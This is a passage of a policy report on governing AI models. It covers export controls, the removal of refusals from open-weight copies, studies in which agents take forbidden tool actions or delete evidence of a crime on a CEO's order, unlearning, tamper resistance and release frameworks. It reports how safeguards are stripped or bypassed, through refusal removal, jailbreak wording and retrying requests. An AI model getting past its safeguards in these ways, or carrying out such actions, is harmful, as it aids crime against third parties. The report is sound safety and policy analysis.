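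Rozenshtein considers what else the government might claim to control. Weights fit the export rules best because they are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them, so a rule on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. The government could instead treat certain answers as controlled technology, such as instructions needed to build cyberattack tools. That theory would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block them.

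Sources disagree about whether the letter covered remote use of the model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter treats remote access as a release, contrary to three advisory opinions that the Commerce Department issued between 2009 and 2014 and still displays on its website. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds it unclear whether the letter covered remote use, because the letter defined export as sending or taking the model out of the country. Anthropic acted as if remote use was covered.

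No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Before the dispute, in January, the House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give the Commerce Department power over remote access to controlled items, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). IAPS thinks the House text is broad enough to cover hosted AI models, while the Senate version covers only rented computing infrastructure. The bill was still before Congress on 30 July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) appeared. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote computing, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting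 GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as a control on the chips that data centres use.

A new law on remote access could determine who may use a model on an American server. It would not cover a downloaded model, because running a private copy involves no remote access. The government would have to act when the developer publishes the weights, but the export rules exclude published software.

### What critics said

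The R Street Institute argued that export controls need physical chokepoints. Inspectors can trace a weapon by its serial number and visit the warehouse where it is supposed to be, but with a cloud service they have nothing to inspect. An American could also query Fable 5 and forward the answers to a foreigner. This is a good objection to sorting users by nationality, but it is less convincing against control over hosted models in general, because the server was a chokepoint and Anthropic cut off access there within hours.

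Other critics objected to how the government had used its power. Just Security and R Street both asked why it had singled out Anthropic when other companies' models reportedly had the same weakness. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, was more concerned that access rules make companies responsible for judging their users' intentions, a job that may conflict with their commercial interests.

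Semafor reported that European officials and other American allies complained about depending on decisions made in Washington. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) warned in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the loss of trust would push foreign customers towards open-weight models. Their main example was GLM-5.2, which they said Z.ai had released under the MIT licence in response to the order, one day after it.

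### Before and after GLM-5.2's weights came out

That chronology is slightly wrong. On 13 June, Z.ai made GLM-5.2 available only to subscribers of its coding service. It published the weights on 16 June, as Willison reports and NVIDIA's page for the model confirms. Training a model of this size takes much longer than a weekend, so the order could have influenced only the timing and the advertising. The *GLM 5.2 FP8* page on Hugging Face does promise "no regional limits".

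The three-day gap makes GLM-5.2 a useful comparison with Fable 5. Until 16 June it was also a hosted model, and Z.ai could have banned a subscriber, added a filter or switched it off for everyone. After that date Z.ai could still do these things on its own servers, but anyone with 1.51 terabytes of storage could keep a copy.

If a researcher had found a dangerous use of GLM-5.2 a week later and the Chinese government had ordered Z.ai to cut off all foreigners, Z.ai could have closed foreign accounts and taken down its download page. But other hosts could have kept serving the model from the weights they already had, and people with private copies could have kept running it. A new classifier like Anthropic's would have protected only Z.ai's own service. China might have persuaded some foreign governments to press hosts in their territory, but it would have had no list of the people with private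 copies. Reddie likewise argues that nobody can practically contain the distribution of published weights.

Access controls are strong while a model runs on its provider's server, but they don't apply to a downloaded copy. Licensing has the same limit, because a licence requirement applies to the company that provides a model to others. It places no duty on a person who runs a downloaded model for private use, since that person provides it to nobody and uses no licensed platform.

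Criminal law still applies to that person. Breaking into a company's network is the same crime whether the attacker's agent runs on Anthropic's server or on the attacker's own computer. But with no provider to ask who instructed the agent, the police usually have to work backwards from the harm, using the victim's records, payments and the addresses of machines involved in the attack.

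## What happens to trained refusal once the weights are public

Someone who downloads a model gets its trained refusal but not the provider's filters, logs and bans. Until someone changes the weights, a copy of GLM-5.2 is as likely to decline a request on a private machine as on Z.ai's own server.

### Why refusal is easy to remove

A language model acquires most of its abilities in the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. It can then write software, explain chemistry and imitate most kinds of letter. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data. It makes the model more likely to decline certain requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights. Developers could hardly remove all of it, because the same skill, such as finding flaws in a program, can often help both the program's owner and a thief.

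The organisation Tech Against Terrorism saw signs of this hidden knowledge when it asked 27 models for help with terrorist activity. The models complied with 17 per cent of prompts that stated a harmful purpose, but with 42 per cent when the same requests claimed to come from a researcher. So they could have answered many of the prompts they refused.

People who have a model's weights can cheaply remove most of its refusals while keeping most of its ability. The modified copy sometimes performs worse than the original, and the outcome is less predictable for the largest models.

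A developer can't patch private copies the way Anthropic patched Fable 5, so it has to apply any remedy before release. Some developers try to make safeguards resist tampering, or leave dangerous material out of the training data so that there is less for tampering to unlock.

### Ordinary and modified copies compared

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, testing 50 unsafe prompts on 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The prompts asked for things like election disinformation, criminal instructions and ways to evade regulation, and nearly all were worded as direct requests. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0 per cent of the prompts, and the unmodified models with 19.2 per cent. Size made little difference, and some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion.

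GPT-5 graded the answers, and its verdicts on whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's in 99.7 per cent of a sample of 300. The comparison between original and modified models is less exact than the grading, because five originals can't be paired one-to-one with 20 modified models. Sokhansanj also counted nonsense and technical errors as refusals, so some of the modified models' remaining refusals may be malfunctions.

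The pilot of Tech Against Terrorism's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark gave a similar result in July 2026. Two of the 27 models tested were publicly available copies whose safety training other people had removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Across the whole sample, the models refused 57 per cent of requests outright and answered another 15 per cent after warning the user. The testers graded nearly 2,500 answers, so the figure for each modified copy rests on only about 90.

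The pilot was an easy test for the ordinary models. Each prompt was a single question, with no follow-up or retry after a refusal, and the prompts covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. Even so, the models complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about keeping an operation secret, planning with agents and running autonomous operations, though they refused about 80 per cent of those about explosives. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, came out safest. Falcon3's result suggests that a developer can train fairly strong refusals into a model it intends to publish.

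Working with the AI security company Alice, the Financial Times stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), carried by The Irish Times. The modified model then answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details and stories describing child sexual abuse. The newspaper gave examples but no compliance rates, so its test is better evidence of how easily safeguards can be removed than of how often a modified model complies. Google replied that the problem is "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

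Removing refusals doesn't make a model more knowledgeable. A small model that never refuses may still give a wrong answer, and a would-be attacker may not be able to tell. Tech Against Terrorism tried to allow for this by comparing answers with what a competent person could find through ordinary web searches. About a third of all the answers gave real help beyond that.

### Unmodified models that seldom refuse

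Some attackers won't need a modified copy. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro still had their safeguards when AISI ran its hacking tests, but refusals hardly hindered the tests. V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, mostly in reverse engineering (figuring out how a finished program works), and AISI got past this by retrying a few times.

Repeating a request works because refusal is partly random. If a model refuses a certain request half the time, and each attempt is independent, it will refuse five times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time.

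UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive operations. Just Security reports that in another US government test, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

These models had little refusal to remove. For hacking, that may be partly deliberate, because security teams attack their own networks to find vulnerabilities and couldn't use a model that refused every such request. It is harder to think of a legitimate reason for a model to help with romance scams.

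### How many people use modified copies

Someone who can't modify a model can download one that another person has modified. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original modified models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Others compressed these to run on ordinary computers and republished them, which added 8,164 copies, or 2.4 for each original. Production rose sharply in November 2025, after free software automated the work. The average went from about 89 new originals a month to about 338, and the number of people making them grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

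The copies keep a modified model available even if its maker withdraws it. Three accounts published 52 per cent of the copies, and one of them, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs reports that copies of that account's models are still in circulation. These totals are approximate, because a language model sorted the search results and nobody checked the sorting against human judgement.

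Other counts differ because they use different search terms, but they are also in the thousands. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story from the American broadcaster NPR, reports over 6,000 models modified with the most common technique, up from about 600 in 2024. In July, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Hugging Face has taken down one that its publisher marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remain.

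Downloads are a better guide to use than the number of models, and they suggest that modified copies were a small part of the total in 2025. The 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's survey had 43.1 million recorded downloads by September of that year. A single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) gives an average of 15,461 downloads per model, compared with about 5,500 in Sokhansanj's data, but it includes an ordinary base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, which accounts for 20 million downloads.

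The share has probably grown since then. The developer of the automated software told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. By that count, the software alone had generated almost a third of Sokhansanj's all-time total in about six months.

None of these figures measures the number of users. Someone who rents a new machine every week may download the same model each time, and a copy passed on by memory stick never appears in the statistics. So nobody knows what fraction of self-hosted agents run on modified weights.

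Not everyone who downloads a modified model is a criminal. WYSU mentions cybersecurity researchers, police simulating terrorist attacks and people generating pornography. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend modified models. It classed 25 per cent of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, because they could serve lawful or harmful purposes.

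Most ready-made copies are also much weaker than the models that score highest on the hacking tests. About 41 per cent of the entries in 10a Labs' survey have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, compared with 700 billion for GLM-5.3. A person who downloads a typical modified model gets an agent that rarely refuses but can't do much, while a group with its own server and some expertise can modify a far stronger model.

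### Where refusal still works

Unlike institutional controls, trained refusal needs no company or state to apply it. An unmodified copy of a model can decline a request on a machine with no internet connection, or on a server in a country whose police don't cooperate with foreign governments. Refusal also comes before the harm, whereas an investigation usually starts afterwards.

Trained refusal works on people who don't change the model because they lack the skill, don't know it is possible or don't care enough to try. Someone acting on impulse may give up after a refusal. Ready-made copies that don't refuse make this group smaller, since switching to one takes a single download. For a laptop-sized model, that takes a few minutes for anyone who knows where to look.

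Refusal may hold up better inside organisations, where the person giving the order often isn't the person who controls the weights. Suppose a company runs an open-weight model on its own server, and a manager asks it to falsify safety records. If the model declines, the manager can't alter it without help from the technical staff, and would have to tell them why or give them a good excuse. The staff might refuse, or remember the request later. The manager could use a modified model at home instead, but it wouldn't have access to the company's files or accounts. This protection disappears if the company's owner gives the illegal orders, or if the technical staff go along with them.

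### Refusing to answer and refusing to act

An agent can do harm by sending a payment, changing a record or running a command, even if it writes nothing harmful. Much refusal training uses conversations, so a model may learn to decline requests in words without learning to avoid harmful actions.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested five open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the same harmful requests twice, once as ordinary chat questions and once with tools, such as one that changes a student's grade or one that makes a bank transfer. In chat, the models refused between 44 and 76 per cent of the requests. With tools, they took unsafe actions on between 10 and 52 per cent of the requests they had refused in chat.

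Alibaba's Qwen3-14B did worst, refusing three-quarters of the requests in chat and then taking an unsafe action on about half of those. A model from the Canadian company Cohere had the lowest figure, but it seldom used its tools, and whenever it used one on a harmful request, the action was unsafe.

Larger models have the same weakness. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in fields such as medicine, finance and law. They counted how often each model avoided attempting a forbidden action, such as opening confidential patient records. Five of the seven scenarios in each field used jailbreak wording, and the other two were plain requests. In some trials the researchers added a safety instruction to check whether an action was authorised and to decline improper requests.

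| Model | Weights | Trials with no forbidden action, without the safety instruction | With the safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 80% | 95% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Closed | 33% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 31% | 73% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 30% | 64% |
| GLM-4.7 | Open | 23% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 21% | 38% |

Claude's lead comes mostly from not using the tools. Without the safety instruction, it used none in 74 per cent of trials. In trials where a model used at least one tool, all six models avoided forbidden actions only 11 to 24 per cent of the time. Even with the safety instruction, DeepSeek V3.2 attempted a forbidden action in 31 per cent of the trials in which its final message refused the request.

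The safety instruction helped every model, but it is part of the system prompt, the text that an agent's operator puts before each task. A hospital that hosts its own agent can include such an instruction, but a gang will leave it out or write one that tells the agent to disregard safety.

*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) gave agents commercial tasks in which they could choose copyrighted material. Open-weight models chose far more of it when users told them to dismiss legal constraints. Closed models complied with the law more often without such instructions and were less affected by them. An explicit instruction to obey copyright law greatly reduced violations in every model family. On this evidence, whether an open-weight agent follows the law depends heavily on what its principal wants. Intent alignment would predict this dependence, and the law-following proposal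 is meant to prevent it.

Agents also break the law when nobody asks them to. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on innocent requests that an agent could carry out either lawfully or in breach of EU rules, such as those on data protection and discrimination. The open-weight models acted lawfully in 38 to 53 per cent of runs, and the best closed model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 55 per cent. Adding the text of the relevant law to Gemini's instructions made a negligible difference. Stronger refusals wouldn't fix this, because the requests were innocent and the agents broke the law in how they fulfilled them.

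*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) is the closest test of how an agent responds to an illegal order from a principal. In its scenario, an agent monitors staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. An employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to meet the chief executive in the basement, and then sends a message saying they are trapped and bleeding. The chief executive tells the agent that the employee has been dealt with permanently and orders it to delete the employee's messages.

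Rivasseau ran this test ten times on each of 16 models in January 2026. Among the unmodified open-weight models, GLM-4.7 deleted the messages every time, DeepSeek V3.2 nine times, Llama 3.3 seven times and Kimi K2 Thinking five times. Several closed models complied as often, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which did so every time. The two Claude models never deleted the messages. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 refused all ten times, and each time tried to get help for the employee.

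A developer can build an agent that refuses a flagrantly criminal order from its principal, as GPT-5.2 does. But in Cartagena and Teixeira's trials, where the wrongdoing was mostly improper access to data, the same model attempted a forbidden action 69 per cent of the time when it had no safety instruction. A developer that wanted to publish a law-following agent would have to train it on these less obvious offences too, and anyone with the weights could still undo that training.

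## Removing dangerous capability before release

Training a model to refuse a dangerous task leaves the skill in its weights, so a user who removes the refusal gets the skill. A developer could avoid this by publishing a model that lacks the skill, an approach called capability removal. Such a model would fail at the task even if it didn't refuse. Like refusal, capability removal works on a private machine without a provider to enforce it.

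When a model fails at a task, testers can't easily tell from its output whether it lacks the skill or has learned not to show it. They find out by trying to restore the skill. If a handful of training examples is enough, most of the skill was probably still in the weights.

No removal is permanent, because anyone with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch, as Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, point out. Developers can only aim for tamper resistance, meaning that undoing a safeguard takes a lot of effort even for someone who has the weights. Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, set two conditions for a successful removal:

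$$\text{damage to other skills} \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{a,\,f}\ \text{score on the dangerous task} \le \tau$$

Here *a* stands for any attack within a given budget and *f* for any way of asking the question. The model's best score across all attacks and phrasings must stay below the limit τ, while the harm to its other abilities stays below ε. Either condition is easy to meet alone. For example, a model with all its knowledge removed would meet the first.

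### Leaving material out of the training data

One way to remove a capability is to keep the subject out of a model's pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with the same design but different data. They wanted to remove knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon, and used harmless questions about virology and laboratory methods as a stand-in for it.

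Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 biology texts. More than 90 per cent of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then read the rest and removed those too close to the dangerous subject. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, including much harmless biology.

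The standard test of what the models knew offers four answers per question, but anyone who always picks the longest one scores 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, and made a second version in which the model rates each answer separately. On the second version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their scores in other subjects didn't fall.

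The researchers then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). The models still resisted this training, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Filtering also kept working after the harmless fine-tuning that companies routinely do to adapt a model to their work. Circuit breaking, a rival safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working after training on ordinary Wikipedia text.

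However, these attacks were small. They used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training and took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost about $70 at the $2 an hour GMI Cloud charges for a slightly older chip. This is therefore a minimum price for restoring the knowledge, and a well-funded group could spend far more.

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstracts.

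O'Brien and colleagues observe that a model with a search tool adds little, because a person could use the same tool to find the information. This is more reassuring for a chatbot that repeats one paper than for an agent, which can find and compare hundreds of papers in the time a person takes to read a few. Filtering probably protects best against harms that depend on knowledge an agent can't easily look up.

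Filtering training data works better for some subjects than for others. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compared the available studies and found that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can give lasting protection, but that filtering out toxic language or narrow scientific topics did not. Filtering was also ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and they suspect that the details of how a developer filters matter a great deal. A developer may discover a mistake only at the end of a long training run, and would then have to start again.

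### Deleting a skill from a finished model

A developer has to filter training data before it knows what the model will be able to do, but it can apply unlearning to a finished model. The developer trains the model further to disrupt its handling of chosen material, and uses a second set of examples to preserve its other skills. If this worked reliably, a developer could test a model, find a dangerous skill and remove only that. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning.

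In November 2026, Proud and Fram tested a range of unlearning methods on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tried to remove harmless knowledge and skills, such as facts about film directors and the ability to program in Perl. No single method removed the target, withstood attack and left related skills intact.

The Perl experiments show why it is hard to do all of this at once. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the model the researchers used has 36. When they edited all the layers together, its Perl got slowly worse for hundreds of steps, then collapsed, with the share of problems it solved falling from 46 to 11 per cent in six steps. That leaves little chance to stop at the right moment. In three of five further runs, the edits damaged the model's ability to use another programming language, Bash, before they had removed enough Perl. The researchers then added Bash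 to the skills that the training was supposed to protect, but all five new runs still damaged it.

Editing a single layer did much less damage to other skills. All five runs removed the intended amount of Perl ability and kept that damage within the limits. But training on just eight examples restored at least half of the Perl ability each model had lost.

The models also kept knowledge that a developer using only an ordinary test would have thought was largely gone. After the deepest edits, models picked the right completion of a geography statement only 47 to 60 per cent of the time. But when Proud and Fram asked about each possible answer as a yes-or-no question, the model gave the true answer the highest probability of "yes" every time.

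Rounding can also lead a developer to overestimate the effect of unlearning. Developers often train a model with more precise numbers than they publish it with. In the published format, a weight near 0.0123 can only take values about 0.00006 apart, so a change of less than half that amount disappears. In some of the early Perl runs, the effect of unlearning was two to seven times smaller in the saved copy than in the version the researchers had been training. Developers therefore need to test the exact files they intend to release.

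Proud and Fram also tried to find where a model stores a fact before deleting it, but none of the four methods they tested clearly worked better than an untargeted edit. They think one reason is that training spreads related ideas across the same weights. They conclude that unlearning alone cannot currently justify an open-weight release. They used small models and harmless skills, so a large model might behave differently, but its dangerous and useful knowledge would also have to share weights.

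### Training safeguards to resist change

Another approach leaves the skill in the model and tries to make the safeguard harder to remove. In Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a well-known method from 2024, the developer trains the model by repeatedly simulating attempts to fine-tune the safeguard away and adjusting the weights to make those attempts less effective.

O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and unreliable. They cite two later studies in which TAR withstood fine-tuning poorly and the treated models wrote less fluently and did worse on unrelated tasks.

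Newer methods have had similar trouble. Proud and Fram trained three models to keep refusing when someone edits the weights directly to suppress refusal. Under that attack, they refused at least 89 per cent of requests, while three models with ordinary refusal training refused none. But when the researchers fine-tuned all six models instead, every one had lost most of its refusals by the first check, after eight steps. They also tested a 2026 defence designed to mislead attackers about which part of the model produces refusals. Five of the twelve models they prepared were sound enough to attack. Those five refused at least 98 per cent of requests before the attack and at most 3 per cent after it.

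Removing dangerous capability is difficult partly because the developer has to settle on a defence before publishing the weights, while attackers can choose their method afterwards and may use one that nobody had thought of at release.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried capability removal on Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models. During development, it found that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights to favour successful attempts. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

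Moonshot also trained a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal for comparison, and tested both on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. In each task, the agent gets a program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the agent's choosing. The comparison version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 per cent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent.

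Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one model to the next. The removal took away 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent, and a harder test might show a clearer difference between the two versions. Even so, the released model can exploit four out of five of these flaws.

This is roughly what one would expect if hacking ability grows out of general coding skill. To exploit a flaw, an agent reads unfamiliar code, works out what an unusual input will do, writes a short program to try it, and corrects the program when it fails. A programmer fixing a bug does almost the same thing. Moonshot could delete material about attacks, but it couldn't remove these skills without ruining a model it sells mainly for coding. In its launch post on the Kimi site, Moonshot attributes the model's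 improvement to far more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

Filtering might achieve more than this experiment shows. Moonshot started K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and filtered the data only in the later stages of training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. A coding model trained without any material about attacks might be considerably worse at them, though Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work.

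The removal can probably also be reversed. The unfiltered version shows how much the same base model learns from security material. Anyone with the weights could train the filtered version on that material, though for a model of this size that would take a well-funded group with a skilled team.

Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a standard of marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible, and not a promise that the model is harmless. On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent. Removing capability moved K3.1 Pro from above that score to below it, so by this comparison the release added little risk.

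Moonshot also says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This comparison is weaker because safeguards keep criminals from using those models' full ability, so an open-weight model can score lower on a test and still give criminals abilities they didn't have before.

### Testing on the assumption that safeguards will fail

A downloaded model's safeguards may not last, so a developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know what it could do without them. OpenAI tested this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained private versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They let the biology version browse the web during training, which matters because a model can use information it finds even if it never learned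 it.

The modified versions of gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the level OpenAI classes as "High" risk. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

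OpenAI's worst-case estimate is a much better basis for a release decision than counting how often the ordinary model refuses. Few attackers could match OpenAI's expertise in training its own models, so its worst case was probably worse than anything most of them could have produced at the time. But the weights stay public while training methods, data and agent programs improve, and an estimate made in August 2025 could not account for tools that appeared a year later.

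The gap between open-weight and closed models can also be small. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models on that test were within five points of a human expert's estimated score. A finding that a release adds little can therefore mean that existing models were already strong.

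### Frameworks for deciding on a release

Two proposals from 2026 try to turn this kind of testing into a regular procedure. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote one of them, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, for Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. They started from an existing framework for advanced AI, identified the steps that assume the developer can still monitor users or withdraw the model, and adapted those steps for a developer that can do neither.

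The framework has "red lines", which are outcomes that a developer must not allow, and "yellow lines", which are warning signs that a model is getting close to them. Tse and colleagues want test results to trigger action at a lower level of ability for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because no later control will reduce the risk. A developer should also consider where the model will run, who might misuse it and how well society could cope with the harm. The framework applies only to models near the frontier. Misusing these models takes substantial computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger to come mostly from well-resourced groups.

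Zhang proposes that before running any tests, developers specify the imagined attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. A finding that a model is safe means little without such a description, since a lone amateur and a state laboratory could do very different things with the same weights. Specifying the attacker in advance would also make results from different companies easier to compare and prevent a developer from choosing a convenient attacker after seeing the results.

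Developers can also release in stages, offering a model on their own servers first and publishing the weights later. Casper and colleagues recommend this because the developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still decide not to publish the weights. When Moonshot launched the hosted version of K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Twelve days is enough time to notice an obvious problem, but perhaps not to notice a misuse that takes a criminal group months to develop.

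People disagree about how much weight to give marginal risk. If each developer asks only whether its model adds much risk beyond the last one, small increases can add up to a level of danger that nobody would have accepted in a single release. A fixed limit avoids this, but it may require a developer to hold back a model when a rival has already published an equally dangerous one. The developer would then lose customers without making anyone much safer. A fixed limit therefore works best if it binds every developer, which a voluntary framework can't ensure.

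### Ordinary crime needs no special knowledge

Removing a capability is most promising when the harm depends on a specialised field that most users do not need. Biological weapons fit this description fairly well. A model without knowledge of advanced virology is less useful to some researchers, but it can still write software, translate contracts and answer customers' questions.

Most crimes that an agent might commit don't depend on such a field. An invoice for work that nobody did looks just like an honest one. Writing a message that tricks someone into giving up a password takes the same skills as writing a real help desk message, and an agent resets a password the same way whether it is working for the account's owner or a thief. Whether the act is a crime depends on facts such as whether the customer owes the money or the owner has agreed. Those facts aren't in the training data, so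 no developer can filter them out.

The extortion case that O'Keefe and colleagues describe is mostly of this kind. The agent reads a chat group, works out who a member is from public records and writes a persuasive message. A journalist or a debt collector might ask an agent to do each of those things for a lawful purpose. The fabricated images are a partial exception, because few honest tasks need the ability to make them. Casper and colleagues describe filtering child abuse images out of training data as a widely accepted safeguard for image generators. But the gang could threaten its victim with something else, and the developer can't remove the ability to write a threatening letter while keeping the model able to write ordinary ones.

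Refusal can deal with some of these cases because the agent sees the request before acting. An agent that reads "get the money before he finds out we never did the work" knows the invoice is false and can decline to send it. This protection is fragile, since a user can leave out the incriminating sentence or train the refusal away. But an agent that can refuse can at least treat lawful and unlawful requests differently, whereas capability removal takes the skill away from everyone.

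For ordinary crime, removing knowledge could even make an agent worse at refusing. An agent that had never read about fraud would be bad at spotting it, which is a problem for a bank that uses agents to catch suspicious payments. A law-following agent also has to know how people launder money to recognise when its principal has asked it to help them do so.

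## Government control over the publication of weights

A government can act on a model itself only before the developer publishes the weights. Until then, the developer holds every copy, and authorities in its country can order it to test the model, delay publication, remove a capability or keep the weights private. After publication, a government can still pursue people who misuse the model and companies that host it or sell chips to run it, but it can't change the model or take it back.

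### Why nobody can undo publication

A developer can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, but about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people kept sharing them.

A government that delays a harmless model by mistake can allow its release a month later, with only a month's use lost, but a government that allows a dangerous release by mistake can't undo it. Waiting therefore makes most sense when the government is likely to learn something soon, for example because testers are halfway through their work. The case for waiting weakens with time, as hospitals, researchers and small companies go without the model, and it largely disappears once another developer publishes an equally capable one.

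Chinese developers make most of the strongest open-weight models, so China's rules matter most. Since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, observers have predicted that Beijing would force Chinese developers to keep their weights private (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*), but the developers have continued to release them.

### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The draft list has no legal force until the ministries adopt it, but the proposal, published as Announcement No. 48 (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), also requires companies to register exports of the technologies on it from that day.

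A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The ministry can add further cases by notice. Companies must also register exports they had begun but not finished by 16 October. The company reports who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price. These details suit a sale to one foreign customer much better than a free download, which has no particular recipient or destination.

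The announcement doesn't describe any review or approval of registrations. In answers to reporters carried by CCTV News (2026), the ministry said companies decide for themselves whether their technology falls under the duty. The ministry said it aims to learn what companies want to export and to guard against possible risks.

#### Thresholds for large models

Under the draft, a model's core technology needs an export licence if it meets any one of three conditions, which Rong (2026), in *China's “AI ban” shakes the world*, sets out:

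- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

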